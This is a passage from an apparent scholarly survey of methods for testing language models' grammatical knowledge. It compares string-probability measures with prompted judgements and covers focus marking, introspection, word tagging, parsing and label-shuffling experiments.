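The comparison in the third experiment was unfair to prompting. A prompt succeeded only if the model preferred "Yes" for good sentences and "No" for bad ones, while string probabilities only had to rank the two sentences of a pair. Leivada and colleagues objected to the same mismatch. In the fourth experiment, both methods compared two sentences. Every model that was above chance did better with these prompts than with prompts about single sentences, but measuring string probabilities directly still usually gave better results than prompting.

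Hu and Frank explain the gap with an idea from developmental psychology. Young children often fail a test of an ability they have because they don't understand the experimenter's question or can't hold all of it in memory. Psychologists call these difficulties *task demands*. If models face them too, the gap between methods should be largest in the weakest models, because these may have learned the grammar but, unlike stronger models, be unable to handle the question.

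They tested 13 models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on 650 BLiMP pairs and on the pairs from the PNAS retest. Direct measurement was generally more accurate than prompting. Its lead shrank as models grew, though for grammar the trend was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). In two of the five model families, Pythia and OLMo, prompting barely beat chance at any size, which may partly be due to the scoring of answer order described above. The evidence from word prediction is stronger, and there the gap also narrowed within a single model during training. OLMo 7B's direct scores levelled off early, while its answers to the prompt kept improving.

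### Competence and performance

Since Chomsky, linguists have separated *competence*, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from *performance*, what the speaker does on a particular occasion with limited memory and attention. Researchers disagree about whether language models have a similar distinction. The linguist Roni Katzir argues that they don't, because people can often recover from a mistake if they have more time, but a model computes the same probabilities however long anyone waits. On his view, a model's mistakes therefore show what it doesn't know.

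Hu and Levy suggest applying the distinction to models by treating the probabilities a model gives to sentences as its competence and its answers to prompts as its performance. A wrong answer could then mean that the model has the information but can't use it to answer. They point out that solved examples in the prompt, or a chance to write out reasoning first, can correct a model's errors. This is some evidence against Katzir, since a model's answer can change while its weights stay the same. But the examples may teach the model something new, so a corrected error doesn't always mean that the model already had the knowledge.

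The proposal defines string probability as the standard. This is reasonable as long as prompts do worse than string probability, because a clumsy question could hide knowledge the model has. In larger models, however, prompts sometimes do better, and it's harder to see how a question could reveal more grammar than the model has.

### Larger models do better when asked

Ide and colleagues compared nine ways of getting judgements out of large models. The table gives BLiMP accuracy for three of them. In the yes/no column, the model counts as choosing the sentence for which "Yes" is more probable, so a general bias towards "Yes" does not lower its accuracy.

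| Model | String probability | Forced choice | Yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 79.6% | 77.4% | 73.6% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 77.1% | 81.9% | 88.9% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 82.5% | 76.5% | 84.1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 82.3% | 80.5% | 84.0% |
| Qwen2-57B | 80.4% | 80.8% | 89.0% |
| Qwen2-57B-Instruct | 79.7% | 82.5% | 86.8% |

The yes/no question gave higher accuracy than string probability in five of the six models, and two of the scores are slightly above the 88.6% that individual people achieved. The "Instruct" models are versions that developers trained further to follow requests. In Llama-3, this training raised yes/no accuracy by 15 points, while accuracy by string probability fell slightly. The model probably got better at answering the question, since it seems unlikely that it learned much new grammar at this stage. Qwen2 did best without the extra training, so that training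 isn't always necessary.

Ide and colleagues also combined the two methods. They put the words "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable" in front of each sentence and measured the probability of the whole string. This beat plain string probability in every model, by 0.4 to 6.4 points. So the competence a model shows when tested by string probability depends partly on the text that comes before the sentence.

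Song and colleagues tested a wider range of models, 21 open ones with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. They used 670 sentence pairs from BLiMP and 378 from *Linguistic Inquiry*, a journal of theoretical linguistics, and asked about each pair with eight differently worded prompts. Prompting was more accurate than comparing string probabilities for models with at least 70 billion parameters, and less accurate for smaller ones.

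Although both methods were accurate, they agreed surprisingly little about which pairs were hard. Two methods that are each right most of the time will often agree by luck, so Song and colleagues used *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose prompting and string probabilities are each right on 90% of pairs. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right on 81% of pairs and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they agreed on 86.5% instead, kappa would be (0.865 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.25. Song and colleagues found a kappa of about 0.25, so the two methods mostly failed on different pairs. If prompting only added noise to the knowledge behind string probabilities, it would be strange for prompting to succeed on so many of the pairs where string probabilities fail.

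### Does a model consult its own probabilities?

Linguists assume that people judge a sentence by consulting their own sense of the language. A model might similarly base its answer on the probabilities it would give to the sentence. This would be a form of *introspection*, and it would justify using prompts to study the model's grammar.

There was already some evidence that models can introspect. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained models to predict features of their own output, such as whether a reply would be an even number. They also trained a second model on the same facts about the first. Llama-3-70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o is generally the stronger model. Binder and colleagues took this to mean that Llama had access to information about itself that its training examples did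 not contain.

Song and colleagues objected to this comparison because Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways. A model could predict its own behaviour better than a very different model could, simply because it resembles itself more closely. A fairer comparison would use two nearly identical models. OLMo's developers, for example, have released models that differ only in the random order of their training data.

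For every pair of models A and B, Song and colleagues measured how strongly A's answers to prompts correlated with B's string probabilities. If A introspects, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match its twin's:

r(answers of A, probabilities of A) > r(answers of A, probabilities of B)

On the 294 sentence pairs where the models disagreed most, a model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than its twin's. Correlations were somewhat higher between more similar models, so the answers contained real information about language, but no correlation exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. A second experiment, on predicting the last word of news sentences, encyclopedia text and nonsense, also found no advantage for a model's own probabilities.

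Song and colleagues acknowledge that their null result has limits, and larger or closed models might behave differently. Using a closer twin also makes the comparison fairer but leaves a smaller difference for the model to detect in itself. But models also did no better at predicting themselves than at predicting less similar relatives, once Song and colleagues had adjusted for how similar the models were. Binder and colleagues' work doesn't directly contradict this, because they had trained their models to predict themselves, which someone who simply asks a model about grammar has not done.

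### Stress, bold type and invented markers

Pasternak extended the comparison to stress, which in English can decide whether a sentence fits its context. If someone asks "Who did Phil give a book to?", then "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good answer and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is an odd one. Linguists call the stressed part the *focus*. Both sentences are fine by themselves, so a model has to use the context to tell which is better.

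Pasternak wrote 282 pairs of this kind by hand and marked the focus in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics. The 17 models came from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families and had between 0.6 and 35 billion parameters. String probabilities beat chance in every model, and in small models they also beat prompts. But some of the larger models did far better with forced-choice prompts. Gemma 4 31B reached 95.3%, the highest score in the study, and Qwen3.5 27B reached 91.3%. Prompts overtook string probabilities at sizes well below the 70 billion parameters of the earlier study, which suggests that the crossover depends on a model's generation as well as its size.

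Without the context, the larger models still scored slightly above chance, so some items contained clues to the answer. These clues can't explain the main result, because scores were much higher with the context.

Pasternak's explanation is that models seldom put words in bold or capitals unless the text already contains some. Both sentences of a pair are therefore improbable as output, which makes them harder to tell apart by probability. In a forced-choice prompt, the marked words are part of the input, so it doesn't matter how rarely the model would produce such formatting. The prompt also presents both sentences together, which makes it clearer what the model has to compare.

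This explanation makes a prediction. With even stranger markers, string probabilities should suffer more than forced choice. Pasternak made up ten markers from random symbols, which gave sentences like this:

`Lucy only $:#swam#:$ yesterday.`

Accuracy generally fell, and by more for string probabilities than for forced choice. This difference remained after Pasternak accounted for string probabilities often starting higher. Forced choice clearly did better in twelve cases, up from five. String probabilities were still more accurate than chance in every model. Since no model can have seen these markers in training, the models' knowledge of focus doesn't depend on capitals and bold type.

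This helps explain how prompts can outperform string probabilities without extra knowledge of grammar. String probability has limits too. It works well for sentences in an ordinary style but less well for sentences that a model would hardly ever write. That may also matter for BLiMP, whose templates produce some very odd sentences, though Pasternak has not yet tested nonsense of that kind.

### Learned facts or comprehension

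Song and colleagues argue that a model's judgements don't draw on the knowledge behind its string probabilities. Pasternak offers two possible explanations if they are right. The judgements could come from learned facts about what people say about grammar, which the model picks up as it might a bread recipe. Their accuracy would then be little evidence of the model's own command of the language. Alternatively, prompts could test something like comprehension, and string probabilities something like production. A language model has to interpret input as well as generate output, and it may not use the same knowledge for both.

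The invented markers count against the simplest version of the first reading. No textbook explains that `$:#` marks stress, so the models can't have memorised these answers. But a model could still have read that the focus of an answer falls on the part the question asked about, and worked out from the context that the odd symbols must mark the focus.

The yes/no results are a problem for the comprehension reading. A yes/no prompt also includes the sentence, so a model that understood it should do well. Yet accuracy on yes/no prompts was about chance with the invented markers. Pasternak suggests that models need to see both sentences side by side, or that the yes/no prompts were poorly worded. Either is possible, particularly as accuracy with the yes/no question was very high on BLiMP.

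Rakshit and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for learned facts. They took seven sentences that critics had used to show that models judge grammar badly, and asked 120 people to rate them from 1 to 7. On six of the seven, people disagreed with the answers the critics had treated as correct. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's at 0.60 when the prompt was neutral. The correlation rose to 0.89 when the prompt told it to answer as a "usage-based" linguist, one who emphasises how people actually speak. When told to answer as an expert in generative syntax, a school that defines grammaticality by formal rules, GPT-4o matched the critics' answers on five of the seven.

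The experiment used only seven sentences, and the correlations could easily change with a larger set. But it shows that one model can judge the same sentence differently depending on whose theory it is asked to apply, so it must have learned something about those theories from text. Rakshit and colleagues see this flexibility as an advantage, since human judgements also vary with education and profession. However, it complicates any attempt to find out what grammar a model has learned from ordinary prose, because the wording of the prompt partly determines which body of opinion the model draws on.

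### What grammar books could teach

A pretraining corpus that covers much of the web will contain grammar textbooks, linguistics papers that mark bad sentences with an asterisk, and forums where learners ask whether a sentence is correct. A model could learn from these how to answer questions about grammar, which would be harmless and even useful, since it removes a task demand. But it could also learn explicit rules, or the verdict on a particular sentence, and so give the right judgement without the underlying ability, much as a student can learn to correct a mistake on paper but still make it in speech.

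The last possibility is a practical concern when test items are published. Hu and Frank note that BLiMP was public before developers collected the training data for any of the models they tested. They don't think this matters much, because they are comparing two methods and see no strong reason for contamination to help one more than the other. But contamination could make prompts look better than string probabilities, especially in large models, which can memorise more. Published pairs come with information about which sentence is good, and this directly answers a metalinguistic prompt. String probabilities may gain little, since the model has read both sentences. The same concern applies to the BLiMP and *Linguistic Inquiry* pairs that Song and colleagues used.

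Memorised verdicts can't fully explain the success of prompts, because forced choice won by a wide margin on new pairs that Pasternak wrote. But new sentences don't rule out earlier exposure to the task. The contrasts with *only*, *too* and question–answer pairs are standard topics in the study of meaning, and linguists usually mark focus in capitals, as Pasternak did in one of the eight conditions. A model trained on papers about these contrasts would have been exposed to the task, though not to Pasternak's sentences. The invented markers remove the familiar notation, but the rules explained in those papers still apply.

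Researchers could try to separate comprehension from knowledge of an explicit rule by not asking for judgements. Pasternak recommends prompts that aren't openly about language, such as requests for computer code. A simpler test might tell a model that Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK, and then ask whether the teacher also got a pen. To answer correctly, the model has to use the stress to interpret the sentence. It could still answer by reasoning from a rule it had read, but copying a verdict from a textbook or a forum would no longer be enough.

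## Having the model label every word of a sentence

A judgement about a whole sentence reveals little about how a model analyses its parts. A researcher can have the model tag every word to learn whether it treats *heads* as a verb in one sentence and a noun in another. A model that writes the tags freely may skip a word or make up a tag. In 2022 Blevins and colleagues introduced *structured prompting*, in which the model tags one word at a time and can choose only from a fixed list of tags.

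### One word at a time

The prompt starts with k demonstrations. Each is a plain sentence followed by the same sentence with a tag after every word. Next comes the new sentence, in full and without tags. The researcher's program then adds the first word again, looks up the probability the model gives to each label as the continuation, and writes the most probable label after the word. It adds the second word, chooses a label for that, and carries on to the end of the sentence. The label for word s_t is

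label(s_t) = argmax over ℓ in L of P(ℓ | c, s_t)

L is the label set, c is the prompt so far (including the labels already chosen), and "argmax" means the label with the highest probability.

In this example, the model labels each word of "They fish here" using only four labels. The scores below are invented log probabilities, so the model's answer is the option with the score closest to zero.

| End of the prompt | PRON | NOUN | VERB | ADV | Label added |
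|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They | −0.2 | −3.0 | −4.1 | −4.6 | PRON |
| They PRON fish | −4.0 | −1.2 | −0.6 | −3.9 | VERB |
| They PRON fish VERB here | −3.8 | −2.9 | −3.5 | −0.4 | ADV |

*Fish* is the difficult word because it is often a noun. The pronoun before it makes a verb more likely, and by then the prompt also contains the label PRON. The untagged copy of the sentence also helps, because these models process text from left to right and would otherwise have to label *fish* before reaching *here*. If the model had chosen NOUN, the mistake would have stayed in the prompt while it labelled the next word, because the method never revises earlier labels.

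Some labels are several tokens long. Multiplying the token probabilities would put long labels at a disadvantage, so Blevins and colleagues average the logarithms instead:

score(ℓ) = (1 / |ℓ|) × Σ log P(y_i | c, s_t, earlier tokens of ℓ)

Here |ℓ| is the number of tokens in the label and y_i is its i-th token. The average can overcorrect. Suppose a model splits PRON into *PR* and *ON* and gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.99. The score is ½ (−1.20 − 0.01) = −0.61. A one-token label with a probability of 0.5 scores lower, at −0.69, even though PRON as a whole has a probability of only 0.30. Labels whose endings are easy to guess therefore have some advantage, and which labels those are depends on how the model splits words into tokens.

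In preliminary tests, most details of the prompt's format made little difference, except whether the model repeated each word along with its tag. When Blevins and colleagues had GPT-J, a model with about 6 billion parameters, write only the tags ("DET NOUN …"), its score fell by 84% on parts of speech and 79% on named entities. Perhaps the model is worse at matching tags to words when the words aren't in its output.

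In *Decomposed Prompting*, Nie, Yuan and colleagues (2024) avoid the problem by writing a separate prompt for each word. They test this on UD tags in 38 languages. An early mistake can't affect the labels of later words, but the model also can't use the labels it has already chosen.

### GPT-NeoX against a word list

Blevins and colleagues tested seven models on part-of-speech tagging, chunking and named entity recognition in English. The part-of-speech tags came from GUM, one of the UD treebanks, the chunks from CoNLL-2000, and the named entities from CoNLL-2003. For each task, they picked 1,000 test sentences at random and ran the experiment five times, each time with ten randomly chosen demonstrations that covered all the labels where possible. Five of the models belonged to the GPT-Neo series, which was trained on the Pile and ranges from 125 million parameters to the 20 billion of GPT-NeoX.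 The other two were versions of GPT-3, the larger with about 175 billion parameters.

The score for tags is accuracy. For chunks and entities it is F1, which combines precision P (the share of the model's spans that are correct) with recall R (the share of the true spans that it found):

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

| | Tags (accuracy) | Entities (F1) | Chunks (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, 125 million | 64.4% | 15.5 | 36.9 |
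| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion | 68.5% | 39.1 | 37.6 |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion | 70.4% | 40.2 | 53.2 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 83.1% | 53.0 | 39.6 |
| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion | 83.6% | 58.1 | 57.6 |
| Most common label | 17.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Most common label for each word | 80.8% | 47.5 | 61.8 |

The last row comes from a word list that gives each word the label it had most often in the training data. GPT-NeoX's 83.55% on tags is less than three points better than the list's score, and on chunks it did worse than the list. Blevins and colleagues describe the list as a strong baseline, because most words nearly always take the same tag. The list also draws on the whole training set, while GPT-NeoX had only ten tagged sentences in its prompt, which makes the model's result more respectable. Still, the list's score shows that about 80% tagging accuracy is possible without looking at the rest of the sentence.

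The word list mislabels words in unusual roles, such as *fish* as a verb, and its labels for words that weren't in the training data are only guesses. A language model could do better on either kind of word, so a three-point lead is weak evidence that the model handles ambiguous words well. A separate score for ambiguous words would be a better test.

Larger GPT-Neo models did better on tags and entities, and tagging scores rose 13 points between 2.7 and 6 billion parameters. Chunking scores were more erratic, with GPT-J scoring 39.6, well below the 53.2 of a model less than half its size.

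The first demonstration improved accuracy the most. With no demonstrations, GPT-NeoX tagged 17.2% of words correctly, which beats random guessing (5.8%) but not always choosing the most common tag. Accuracy rose to 70.8% with one demonstration, 81.7% with five and 83.6% with nine. A model can't learn what a verb is from a single sentence, and one sentence rarely contains all 17 tags, so most of the first gain must come from knowledge the model already had, with the demonstration supplying the format. Entity labelling improved more slowly, from 10.3 with one demonstration to 58.1 with nine, probably because a typical sentence contains few names.

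GPT-3 did worse than expected. With five demonstrations, its Curie version tagged 66.3% of words correctly, against 79.0% for GPT-J, which is about the same size. Blevins and colleagues dropped the fixed list of labels for Davinci, the largest version, because using it would have cost too much. OpenAI's interface couldn't store the model's state between words, so labelling each word took several requests that each repeated the whole prompt. One run on Curie had already used about 230 million tokens.

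When Davinci wrote out the tagged sentence freely, it scored 59.7% with five demonstrations and 65.9% with ten. Many of its errors were in formatting long sentences. On the items before such errors, it scored 72.9% and 78.0%. These higher scores leave out some of the harder material, and Davinci still scores below a model about a ninth of its size.

Meta's OPT models did much worse than the GPT-Neo series on tags and entities, and they didn't improve with size, up to 66 billion parameters. Blevins and colleagues don't explain this, but for GPT-3 they suggest that the pretraining data may have been different or that the prompt needed adjusting. The Pile may have contained more labelled text than the other corpora, giving the GPT-Neo models more practice at the task, but they couldn't check this because GPT-3's corpus is secret.

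### Typical mistakes

When tagging words, GPT-NeoX mostly confused closely related classes. It tended to confuse proper nouns with ordinary nouns, and to label auxiliaries as verbs. An auxiliary is a helping verb, such as *has* in "She has left". In "She has a car", *has* is an ordinary verb, so the correct label depends on the rest of the sentence. When labelling entities, the model most often mistook ordinary words for parts of names.

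These mistakes were much the same whichever demonstrations the model had seen, although the best set of ten gave GPT-NeoX 4.8 points more on tags than the worst. Blevins and colleagues counted how often each label replaced each other label in each run. For GPT-NeoX, the counts from different runs had an average rank correlation of 0.77 for tags, 0.83 for entities and 0.88 for chunks. For the 2.7-billion-parameter model, the correlations were 0.71, 0.64 and 0.66. The errors therefore depend more on the model than on the choice of demonstrations, particularly in the larger model.

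A model can make some errors of this kind and still understand the sentence. UD tags *is* in "She is tall" as an auxiliary, although it is the only verb there and a school grammar would simply call it a verb. A model that answers VERB has missed a rule of UD but may have understood the sentence. Tagging *fish* in "They fish here" as a noun would be a more serious mistake.

### From tags to trees

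By 2023, a chatbot could tag words in many languages about as well as GPT-NeoX, or better. *ChatGPT Beyond English* (2023) reports that ChatGPT got about 89% of English tags right, compared with 96.2% for XLM-R, a smaller model trained for the task, but that ChatGPT did better than XLM-R in 13 of 17 languages. Researchers have since moved on to *parsing*, in which the model works out how the words fit together.

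One kind is *constituency parsing*, in which the model divides the sentence into nested phrases. Geng, Döner and colleagues (2024), in *Sketch-Guided Constrained Decoding for Boosting Blackbox Large Language Models without Logit Access*, give this example:

`[S [NP [PRP I]] [VP [VBD saw] [NP [DT a] [NN fox]]]]`

PRP, VBD, DT and NN are part-of-speech tags from the Penn Treebank, an older collection of parsed English. VP is the verb phrase "saw a fox", and S is the whole sentence. Geng and colleagues gave GPT-4 four demonstrations and tested it on the shortest quarter of the treebank's test sentences. GPT-4 got 95.4% of the tags right but reached an F1 of only 71.9 on the phrases. These figures slightly overstate its performance, since they leave out the 14% of answers that weren't valid trees. The most common faults were unbalanced brackets and tags that don't exist.

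*Self-Correction Makes LLMs Better Parsers* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) found much the same on the full test set. With five demonstrations, GPT-4 reached an F1 of 73.4 and Llama-3-70B reached 47.9, while a parser trained on the treebank reached 95.8. The language models' trees were often too flat, with too many words attached directly to one node.

Zhang and colleagues then checked every branching in GPT-4's trees against the treebank's training section. GPT-4 was right 81% of the time when the same branching occurred there, and 37% of the time when it didn't. So they wrote a program that finds branchings missing from the training section, shows GPT-4 the closest ones in the treebank, and asks it to try again. This raised GPT-4's F1 to 83.5. They call the method self-correction, but much of the correction comes from the treebank. The examples may have supplied grammar that GPT-4 lacked,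 or only this treebank's conventions for drawing trees.

Further training narrows the gap between general-purpose language models and specialised parsers. *Exploiting Pre-trained Encoder-Decoder Transformers for Sequence-to-Sequence Constituent Parsing* (2026) reports that BART-large, once tuned to write out parse trees, performs about as well as some of the strongest specialised parsers.

*Dependency parsing*, used in UD, links each word to one other word, called its head, and names the relation between them. In "Ekeus heads for Baghdad", for example, *Baghdad* depends on *heads*. Researchers report two scores:

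UAS = words with the right head ÷ all words

LAS = words with the right head and the right relation ÷ all words

Tuned models are now very good at labelling every word of a sentence. Matsuda, Ma and Asahara (2025), in *Step-by-step Instructions and a Simple Tabular Output Format Improve the Dependency Parsing*, trained language models to write the tags first, then the heads, then the relations. On UD's English Web Treebank, Google's gemma-2-9b got 98.6% of tags right, with a UAS of 95.5% and a LAS of 94.1%. UDPipe 2.0, a specialised parser, had a LAS of 91.5%. Using three separate steps raised gpt-4o-mini's LAS to 93.5%, from 91.4% when it wrote the tags, heads and relations in one step.

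The tuned models had the highest LAS in all 17 languages that Matsuda and colleagues tried. But tuning has the same weakness as training a probing classifier, because the model learns the labels from thousands of annotated sentences before the test. When the researchers tuned one model on all 17 languages and tested it on other languages, its LAS was 86.3% for Greek but 53.5% for Turkish.

Early results from prompting without demonstrations were poor. Ezquerro, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2025) reported in *Better Benchmarking LLMs for Zero-Shot Dependency Parsing* that most open models couldn't beat the best baselines that have no access to the sentence, which included random trees. Only the newest and largest Llama models beat them in most languages. Coppola (2026), in *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval*, got a UAS of 12.4% from direct prompting and concluded that language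 models can't produce exact parses by themselves.

That conclusion now looks too strong, or at least too general. In *POS-Signature Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Dependency Parsing* (2026), Afridi, Ali and Passarotti prompted two open models on all 2,077 test sentences of the English Web Treebank. Both had a UAS above 75% without demonstrations, though the prompt listed UD's tags and relations. In *Arabic Morphosyntactic Tagging and Dependency Parsing with Large Language Models* (2026), Adel, Alhafni and Habash tested newer models on Arabic. In *AfriSUD* (2026), Buzaaba, Dione and colleagues built treebanks for nine African languages, including Hausa, Swahili and Yorùbá, and tested several models on them. In all three studies, the models received sentences already split into words.

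| Language | Model | UAS, no demonstrations | UAS, with demonstrations | LAS, no demonstrations | LAS, with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | gpt-oss-120b | 75.1% | 80.4% | 64.7% | 72.4% |
| English | Qwen2.5-72B | 75.7% | 82.1% | 62.9% | 73.2% |
| Arabic | GPT-5.2 | 74.4% | 79.6% | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Arabic | Gemini 3 | 75.3% | 79.6% | 54.7% | 64.2% |
| Nine African languages | GPT-5.2 | 40.4% | 66.5% | 16.5% | 52.5% |
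| Nine African languages | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.8% | 73.0% | 42.4% | 59.2% |

There were three demonstrations for English, ten for Arabic and five for the African languages. Companies have since released stronger models, so the best scores at the end of 2026 may well be higher.

Prompted models still parse much less accurately than trained parsers. Stanza, one such parser, had a LAS of 88.0% on the same English test and 77.5% on the African languages. The gap is much smaller for tagging. On the African languages, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 86.7% of tags right with five demonstrations, against 88.4% for Stanza. In the Arabic study, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 both got over 94% of tags right with ten demonstrations.

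In every row of the table, demonstrations raised LAS by more than UAS. The models were already fairly good at finding which words go together, except for GPT-5.2 on the African languages, and the demonstrations helped most with naming the relation. Afridi and colleagues also found that demonstrations with a similar sequence of parts of speech gave a LAS 1.9 points higher for gpt-oss and 2.7 points higher for Qwen than demonstrations on a similar topic. But they had also matched the first kind for length, so the difference may not be due to grammatical similarity alone.

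### Grammar and convention

In "heads for Baghdad", UD makes *for* depend on *Baghdad* and *Baghdad* depend on *heads*. Buzaaba and colleagues used a related scheme, Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), in which *Baghdad* depends on *for* and *for* depends on *heads*. The two schemes record the same facts about the sentence, and a program can convert either into the other by fixed rules. But a parser that gave UD's answer on an SUD test would get both *for* and *Baghdad* wrong.

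Someone who spoke perfect English but had never seen either scheme couldn't know which answer to give. The information has to come from annotated sentences or a description of the scheme, in the pretraining corpus, the tuning data or the prompt. If a model gets many such arbitrary choices right without demonstrations or detailed instructions, its training data almost certainly included one or the other. Afridi and colleagues accept that their models may have been trained on both the English Web Treebank and UD's guidelines. Matsuda and colleagues suspect earlier exposure to the tagging data, though they found no sign of it for heads and relations.

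By the same reasoning, a model can fail this kind of test and still know the grammar. In the African treebanks, Gemini 3.1 Pro without demonstrations chose the right head for 65% of the possessive links that SUD labels *comp:poss*, but it never got both the head and the label right. For serial verb constructions, in which several verbs in a row form one predicate, it chose the right head for 46% and got both right for none. It often connected the right words but gave the link a broader label, such as the one for modifiers or objects.

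Buzaaba and colleagues think auxiliaries are a deeper problem, because Gemini chose the right head in these cases only 39% of the time. In Nigerian Pidgin, a sentence can contain a chain of auxiliaries before the main verb. SUD makes each one the head of the next, while Gemini produced a flatter structure. In Yorùbá, Gemini made the main verb the root of the sentence, where SUD would attach that verb to a marker called *ni*. But UD also tends to attach grammatical markers to the main verb, so some of these errors could come from a model that follows UD on an SUD test. That would suggest exposure to the wrong treebanks more than weak grammar. Scoring the same output after converting between the schemes would help to separate the two explanations.

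A model must have seen a labelling convention to match it, but seeing it is evidently not always enough. Gemini's LAS on the relation *comp:poss* rose from 0% to only 6.8% with one demonstration and 7.5% with five. The relation occurs mainly in Kinyarwanda, where it appears about 63 times per 1,000 words and sentences average 24 words, so five demonstrations should contain seven or eight cases. The model may have tended strongly to use other labels for possessives, or may not have recognised what the examples had in common.

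Written rules seem to be a poor substitute for examples. In *THIVLVC*, Pommeret, Wagret and Deret (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash revise UDPipe's parses of Latin with UD's guidelines in the prompt. On prose by Thomas Aquinas, the revisions lowered LAS from 82.2% to 75.7%. When the prompt also included five similar sentences from a Latin treebank, LAS rose to 83.3%. Much of the drop with the guidelines alone involved *subtypes*, the finer distinctions that UD writes after a colon, as in *obl:arg*. If these are ignored, LAS fell only from 85.2% to 82.8%. But on Seneca's poetry, which UDPipe parsed badly, Gemini's revisions raised LAS from 57.2% to 70.4% even without examples.

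Pommeret and colleagues also questioned the official answers. Two annotators judged 300 places where these differed from their system's output, without knowing which answer was which. Both chose the same side in 167 cases, and in 89 of those (53.3%) they preferred the system. If the official answers were reliable, the annotators should have preferred them most of the time, though 53.3% is too close to half to show that the system was better. The annotators agreed only moderately (kappa 0.49), so the exact share is uncertain.

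Some of these disagreements came from differences in convention. The treebank that supplied the examples labels *unde* ("from where" or "hence") as an adverb of place, while the test data labels it simply as an adverb. Gemini followed the examples and was marked wrong. Elsewhere the test data was inconsistent, with two labels for the same construction with the verb *pertinere* ("to concern"). In one sentence, the test data wrongly labelled the preposition *ex* as if it introduced a clause.

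Trained people disagree too. Buzaaba and colleagues' annotators were all native speakers, but before they settled their differences, they chose the same head and relation for 94.7% of words in Runyankore and only 76.0% in Kinyarwanda. The disagreements over the other 24% don't show that the Kinyarwanda annotators didn't know their own language. To match the final treebank on those words, a parser has to learn how the team settled its disagreements, which it can't do from ordinary Kinyarwanda text.

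Part-of-speech tags involve some arbitrary choices, though fewer than trees do. GPT-NeoX could have learned to tell the verb *fish* from the noun by reading ordinary English, but it could have learned UD's rule for tagging *is* in "She is tall" only from the ten demonstrations or from treebank files and manuals in the Pile.

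## Changing the labels to separate prior knowledge from learning in the prompt

If GPT-NeoX learned to tag words only from the ten demonstrations in its prompt, any consistent set of labels should work as well as UD's abbreviations. If the score changes when only the labels change, the model must have learned something about those labels in pretraining. Blevins and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-NeoX the same tasks with four sets of labels. Here is "They fish here" tagged with each set. The shuffle and the order of the numbers are invented.

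| Label set | They | fish | here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | PRON | VERB | ADV |
| Shuffled | DET | ADJ | NOUN |
| Integers | 21 | 26 | 13 |
| English names | pronoun | verb | adverb |

The shuffle is the same in every demonstration and in the test sentence, so if ADJ stands for verbs in the demonstrations, it is also the correct answer for a verb in the test sentence. The integers run from 11 to 27 for the 17 parts of speech, and from 11 to 14 for the four types of named entity. The English names for entities keep the prefixes that mark where a span begins, so B-LOC becomes "B-location".

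| Label set | Tags (accuracy) | Points lost | Share of score lost | Entities (F1) | Points lost | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.55% | – | – | 58.05 | – | – |
| Shuffled | 41.44% | 42.11 | 50% | 19.77 | 38.28 | 66% |
| Integers | 61.98% | 21.57 | 26% | 40.40 | 17.65 | 30% |
| English names | 78.11% | 5.44 | 7% | 56.88 | 1.17 | 2% |

When Blevins and colleagues write that shuffling lowered tagging scores by about 50%, they mean that the score halved, not that it fell by 50 percentage points, from 84% to 34%.

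The label names matter, so GPT-NeoX doesn't learn the task from the prompt alone. But it does learn something from the prompt, since it tagged 62% of words correctly when integers replaced the names, while always choosing the most common tag would score 17.8%.

### When the prompt contradicts a label's usual meaning

With shuffled labels, GPT-NeoX gave the original label for the class in 61.4% of its mistakes. In the example, it would write VERB after *fish* even though the demonstrations used ADJ for verbs. If the model had chosen its wrong answers at random, about one in 16 would have been the original label.

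These figures also allow a rough estimate of how well the model still sorted the words into classes. It gave about 41% of words their new label. Of the 58.6% it got wrong, 61.4% received their old label, which is 36% of all words. The model therefore seems to have found the right class for roughly 77% of words, almost the same as its accuracy with English names. Shuffling the labels apparently did little harm to the sorting but often led the model to choose the wrong label.

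Accuracy fell much more for some classes than for others. On adjectives it fell by 96.2% of its original value, and in 93.9% of its errors on nouns, the model answered NOUN. Accuracy on auxiliaries and determiners stayed about the same. Blevins and colleagues conclude that the model does not use the meaning a label has in the demonstrations when it already associates that label with a class.

That explanation fits the adjectives and nouns, but there may be a simpler reason why the model still did well on auxiliaries and determiners. These classes contain a few very common words, such as *is* and *the*. Ten demonstration sentences will almost always include them, so the model can often copy the label from an earlier occurrence of the same word. It can rarely do this for adjectives, because most of them won't be in the demonstrations.

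### Labels that no demonstration contained

Prior knowledge also shows up when the demonstrations leave out a tag. The model can still choose that tag, because it picks from the full list for every word. GPT-NeoX got about half of the adjectives and about half of the punctuation marks right without seeing ADJ or PUNCT in any demonstration. It must have learned roughly what these labels mean during pretraining, though not necessarily from treebanks, since dictionaries also use "adj." for adjectives and the Pile contains plain definitions of some tags.

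Accuracy on labels missing from the demonstrations was close to zero for auxiliaries and for the miscellaneous class of named entities. Including the label in a demonstration helped greatly with locations but much less with adjectives. These scores combine prompts with different numbers of demonstrations, and shorter prompts are more likely to leave a label out, so part of the apparent benefit may come from having more demonstrations overall.

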